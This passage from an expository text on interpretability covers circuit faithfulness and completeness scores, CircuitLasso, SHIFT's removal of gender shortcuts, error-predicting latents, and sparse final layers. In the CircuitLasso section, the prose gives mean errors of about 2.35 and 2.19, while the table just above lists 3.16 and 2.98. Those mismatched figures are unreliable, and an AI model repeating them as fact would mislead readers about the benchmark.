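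faithfulness of C = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the value for the whole model, m(∅) is the value with every component ablated, and m(C) is the value with everything outside the circuit C ablated. If these are 4, 1 and 3, the faithfulness is 2/3, compared with an ideal of 1.

The completeness score applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit. Its ideal is 0, because the rest of the model should be unable to produce the behaviour without the circuit. (The name is confusing, since a more complete circuit has a lower score.)

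The two scores are most useful together. Suppose a behaviour depends on features A and B, and m is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't:

| List | Faithfulness if either is enough | Completeness if either is enough | Faithfulness if both are necessary | Completeness if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If either feature alone is enough, a list with only A passes the keep-only test perfectly, and the completeness score shows that a substitute exists. If both features are necessary, the same list passes the removal test perfectly but fails the keep-only test. These scores therefore distinguish the two cases, whereas a linear fit on independent masks gave them identical coefficients.

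Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs. They selected latents by using gradients to estimate how much changing each one would change the output. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Ablating just a few of the nodes eliminated the behaviour.

Some of those nodes were error nodes rather than latents with a meaning someone could describe. Error nodes stand for whatever the sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct, between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in the activations. When the researchers removed them from the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, the model's performance fell severely. A regression on the latents alone would have had no candidate variable for this part of the computation.

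### CircuitLasso

A network with 32,768 latents at each layer has about a billion possible links between one layer and the next, far too many to test by intervention one at a time. Yin and colleagues avoid the tests by using the lasso. Their method, CircuitLasso, works as follows:

1. Run the model once on each prompt, record the activations at chosen points, and average them over the prompt's tokens.
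2. Use a lasso to predict each later component from the earlier ones. For latents, the candidates usually come from the layer just before.
3. Treat the non-zero coefficients as links. The network's order of computation fixes their direction.
4. To connect the map to a task, run another lasso that predicts the task's target from the latents in a late layer.

The tests covered 17 transformers with known circuits. Sixteen are small synthetic cases, and the other performs indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The error is the number of links that the recovered circuit misses or wrongly includes. The comparison methods, EAP and its more accurate variant EAP-ig, use gradients to estimate the effect of replacing activations with those from an altered prompt.

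| Method | Mean error | Mean runtime |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear version | 2.84 | about 60 seconds |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |

CircuitLasso was therefore almost as accurate as EAP-ig in a third of the time, with an average error of about 2.35 compared with about 2.19. However, a low error is easy to get on this benchmark because its 16 synthetic circuits have only 3.3 links on average. A method that returned no links would have an average error of 3.3.

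Most of CircuitLasso's errors were missing links. In the 16 synthetic cases, it found 40 per cent of the true links on average, compared with 49 per cent for EAP-ig, and in four cases it found none. It added slightly fewer false links than EAP-ig, 0.44 per case against 0.54. On networks like these, an auditor could therefore put some trust in a link that CircuitLasso reports, but very little in the absence of one.

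Yin and colleagues then applied CircuitLasso to latents in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. The target was the linguists' judgement, so step 4 could select latents that predict grammaticality whether or not GPT-2 uses them. The regression also predicted the judgements poorly. At the best penalty strength, it was right on 95.7 per cent of the training sentences but only 72.8 per cent of new ones. With a penalty so strong that the latents had almost no weight, it was still right on 69.1 per cent of new sentences.

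The latent with the largest coefficient responded to words ending in "-self". To check this description, Yin and colleagues replaced "himself" with "him" in "He said that himself was hungry", and the latent's activation at that word fell from 1.35 to zero.

The map linked this latent to an earlier one for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues call the link spurious and suggest the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. Their examples support this view, because the "-self" latent was just as active in "This list includes my name on itself", which has nothing to do with hunger. Averaging over tokens probably makes such links more likely, since it discards information about which word activated which latent.

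A link from a latent for eating to a later one for hunger could be correct, though it also made them uneasy because people get hungry before they eat. A network might well infer hunger from a mention of eating, and the order of its computations need not match the order of events in life.

To test the circuits, Yin and colleagues ablated latents in GPT-2 itself. The faithfulness and completeness scores were comparable to those of Marks and colleagues' intervention-based method. Yin and colleagues also removed individual links, but only in the regression, by setting coefficients to zero. This shows which coefficients the regression's predictions depend on, but not whether GPT-2 passes information along those links, so the link between "-self" and hunger could pass the test even if GPT-2 doesn't use it.

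Yin and colleagues use the coefficients only to rank links and do not treat them as causal effects, partly because the regression leaves out whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct.

### Removing gender from a classifier

A classifier with a known shortcut provides a clearer test. Marks and colleagues trained one to tell professors from nurses using Pythia-70M's activations on their biographies. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women from both professions. In their method, SHIFT, a person inspects the latents in the classifier's circuit and ablates those that should be irrelevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 latents irrelevant, many because they responded to gender.

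Ablating those 55 latents raised the classifier's accuracy on profession from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. The share of its answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. This is good evidence that the classifier had used the latents, because removing them changed its behaviour as expected from their descriptions.

Yin and colleagues repeated the exercise with latents that the lasso had selected, and added two larger models. The table gives the percentage of professions each method got right:

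| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 72.8 | 77.1 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| Linear probing on latents | 84.0 | 90.5 | 95.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 94.2 | 96.0 |
| CircuitLasso, then retraining | 94.2 | 95.1 | 96.9 |

CircuitLasso took 37 seconds on Pythia-70M, compared with 258 for SHIFT, and 107 seconds on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 908. These times exclude the work of interpreting the latents by hand. On the Gemma models, most of the improvement came from retraining the classifier after removing the latents. Before this retraining, CircuitLasso did worse than a simple linear probe.

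Another difference is that SHIFT ablates latents inside the language model, while CircuitLasso removes them from its classifier, which is the sparse regression itself, by setting the corresponding inputs to zero. The regression uses the latents it selected, and its improvement after losing the gender latents is useful to anyone who wants a fairer classifier. But that improvement doesn't show whether Gemma relies on those latents when it writes about nurses.

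### Latents that predict wrong answers

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) selected latents and then intervened on them. The 1B and 4B versions of Gemma 3 answered multiple-choice questions from eight data sets, and the researchers used regressions, including logistic regressions with a lasso penalty, to find latents that predict errors. Latents at the last token of the prompt were fairly informative. Given one wrong answer and one right answer, a regression on these latents gave the wrong one the higher predicted risk of error about 72 per cent of the time.

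Many of these latents tracked the format of the test, so the researchers shuffled the options, varied the prompt's wording, and discarded latents whose activity depended strongly on the answer letter, the template, the order of the options, or simple properties of the text such as topic and length. They also required evidence from at least two data sets. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed every filter. The researchers ranked these by how well they predicted errors and other measures such as the model's confidence, and chose 55 to intervene on.

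The researchers changed one latent at a time, setting it to zero or to its average, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. They measured the effect on the margin, the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and for the highest-scoring wrong one. For latents in the question and the options, changing a selected latent moved the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for a randomly chosen active latent. Changing selected latents also turned 0.189 per cent of wrong answers into right ones, compared with 0.058 per cent for the random ones.

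The selected latents had somewhat more influence than random ones, but editing them rarely changed whether an answer was correct. About 41,000 edits corrected 35 answers and spoiled 36. At the last token of the prompt, however, the selected latents moved the margin less than random latents did (0.154 against 0.237). Reordering the options or rewording the prompt could also reverse the direction of the effect, which is hard to reconcile with a latent that causes mistakes in general.

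A large effect isn't enough either, as an adapted version of HalluSAE, a method for detecting false statements, shows. Its latents moved the margin by 1.76 at the last token, over ten times as much as the selected latents did, but in 3,650 edits they corrected 5 answers and made 9 correct ones wrong. Of the latents it relied on, 95.5 per cent failed the screen for format and topic. These results could come from latents that are active whenever the model is about to choose a letter.

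These experiments changed only one latent at a time, so they could miss errors that several latents cause together, or that a second latent would cause if the first were removed. Still, they give strong reason not to assume that changing a latent that predicts errors will prevent those errors.

### Is the circuit the same for every prompt?

A list can pass the removal test and still describe a task poorly. Li and Subramani examined two more properties. A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter for most prompts in the task, and specific if removing it harms that task more than removing another task's circuit would. They tested five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions.

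For each prompt, they took the top 10 per cent of parts, ranked by estimated effect on the answer. The task's circuit was every part that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They did this with large components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which process each token separately) and again with the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. With EAP-ig as the ranking method, the results were:

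| Measure | Large components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit rather than another's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The large components mattered consistently across prompts, but they weren't specific to one task. For example, removing the addition circuit would lower performance on a science test about as much as removing the science circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks that probably do general work for almost any input. The neurons were specific to their tasks, but few of them mattered consistently across prompts. Sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons and were only slightly more consistent, so they didn't solve the problem.

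The circuits also depended on the choice of method. When Li and Subramani replaced EAP-ig with another way of estimating effects, the two circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 at the level of large components. Under EAP-ig alone, the circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56. Both methods estimate the effects of interventions, so the lasso isn't the only method that produces lists that change with the analyst's choices.

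Large components can sometimes be specific to one kind of task. For example, removing the five attention heads for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B barely affected general tests. The auditor can run the same check with little effort. If the list is meant to explain why emails get high urgency scores, removing the listed features should change those scores more than the classifier's other outputs, such as which department should reply.

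### Choosing features for their joint effect

Features inside a network, like words in a prompt, may matter only in combination. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, address this for cross-layer transcoders. These are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a network's MLP blocks, with features that can write to several later layers. The researchers first rank features by a gradient estimate of their individual effects, then reconsider the ones near the cut-off. For a pair of features a and b, they define

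synergy = M(a, b) − M(a) − M(b)

where M is how much of the original behaviour the features restore. If both features are necessary, the synergy is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If either is enough, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A feature near the cut-off gets a higher rank if its synergy with a sample of features already on the list is positive. Negative synergy doesn't lower its rank, so near-duplicates can still take up places.

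In Llama 3.2 1B, this rescued a feature that responded to tokens starting with "J". The feature had positive synergy with a later feature for given names. It had strong negative synergy with a feature for "Jacob", presumably because the two features overlap on the token "Jacob".

The researchers measured how far the reduced model's next-word probabilities were from the original's, with 0 meaning identical. On indirect object identification in Llama 3.2 1B, 50 features chosen with synergy gave a distance of 1.22, the same as 75 features chosen by individual effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the distances were 0.82 with 50 features and 0.81 with 75. Choosing with synergy therefore leaves a third fewer features to describe, which matters when a language model has to write and test each description.

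The advantage shrank in longer lists and had almost disappeared at 200 features. It also depends on which method is used for comparison. In Gemma, replacing one feature at a time and keeping the 50 with the largest effects gave 0.81. This simpler method stopped improving with longer lists because most single replacements changed nothing. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect when replaced alone, which the researchers attributed to redundancy and compensation by other features.

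The 50 features also left most of the behaviour unexplained. Their faithfulness was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Gemma, and 200 features reached 0.43 and 0.55. These counts are per prompt, so the full list over many prompts is longer. A list of five would presumably do much worse on such a task.

### Making the model itself sparse

A developer can build a model that uses only a short list of features, instead of explaining a dense model with such a list. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) did this for the last layer of a network. In most classifiers, that layer is linear and computes each class's score as a weighted sum of features from the layer before. They kept those features and refitted the weights with an elastic net. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, an accurate layer needed only 20 to 30 features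 per class instead of 2,048.

They then ran keep-only and removal tests on the features with the largest weights, the top ten per class for photographs and the top five for the sentiment of film reviews. The table gives the percentage of correct classifications:

| Final layer | All features | Only the top features | All but the top features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, original | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
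| Photographs, sparse | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| Film reviews, original | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 |
| Film reviews, sparse | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |

In the original sentiment classifier, the five features with the largest weights were nearly useless on their own, and removing them barely affected performance. A list of those five would have explained the classifier badly, even though every weight on it was correct. In the sparse version, the top five features accounted for all of the classifier's performance.

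The sparse list contains exactly the features that its layer uses. The score is their weighted sum, so removing a feature changes the score by its weight times its value, and no other feature in that layer can compensate. If two features are nearly interchangeable, the elastic net may divide the weight between them differently on another sample, but each resulting list is still faithful to the classifier it defines.

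It is less certain that the list explains the original classifier. Wong and colleagues examined Debiased-BERT, a toxic-comment detector trained not to treat words for religions and other identities as signs of toxicity. The features in its sparse version suggested that it now treated such words as signs of harmlessness. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments changed the sparse version's prediction to non-toxic 74.4 per cent of the time. The original classified the same altered comments as non-toxic 62.2 per cent of the time, so the sparse version's features had helped to expose a fault in both. In another test, word substitutions based on the sparse sentiment classifier's features reversed its prediction 73 per cent of the time, but reversed the original's only 52 per cent of the time.

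The inputs to the sparse layer still need interpreting, which Wong and colleagues did using LIME and artificial images that strongly activate each feature. People shown five features and their weights correctly guessed 63 per cent of the time which of three photographs the sparse classifier would score highest for a class. With the original layer, they were right 36 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The descriptions were therefore informative but far from complete.

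In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) go further to make the inputs match their names. They extract latents from an image classifier and name each one using a language model that accepts images. Because they treat each name as only a hypothesis about what the latent does, they have the language model label up to about 1,000 images for each concept and train a new layer to predict those labels. A sparse final layer, fitted with Wong and colleagues' software, then classifies images from the predicted concepts.

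This brings the inputs closer to their names but further from the features the original network used. The names can still mislead because of leakage, which happens when a concept's numerical value carries extra information about the answer. For example, an "anger" score might be 0.7 for angry emails about refunds and 0.9 for other angry emails, so a classifier could use the "anger" column to identify the topic. De Santis and colleagues cite a finding that random words used as concepts can give similar accuracy to meaningful ones. They limit how many concepts can contribute to each decision, which leaves less room for leakage.

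*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) selects latents by how well they explain another model's output, using a method that resembles orthogonal matching pursuit. At each step, the method finds the inputs where predictions from the latents chosen so far differ most from those of a black-box classifier. It then searches the parts of those inputs that affect the classifier's predictions but not yet its own, and adds the latent that best explains the remaining error. On a set of news articles, about 94 latents gave an accuracy of 90.4 per cent, the same as a linear classifier that used 31,477.

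Stammer and colleagues describe this as faithfulness rather than correctness. If the black box relies on a shortcut, the short list will tend to reproduce it, and if the black box relies on something the dictionary lacks, the list can't include it. But only the selection step imitates the black box. Stammer and colleagues train the final weights on the true labels, so those weights need not match how the black box combines the same information. Two classifiers that are each about 90 per cent accurate can disagree on almost a fifth of the articles, so equal accuracy is weak evidence that one explains the other.
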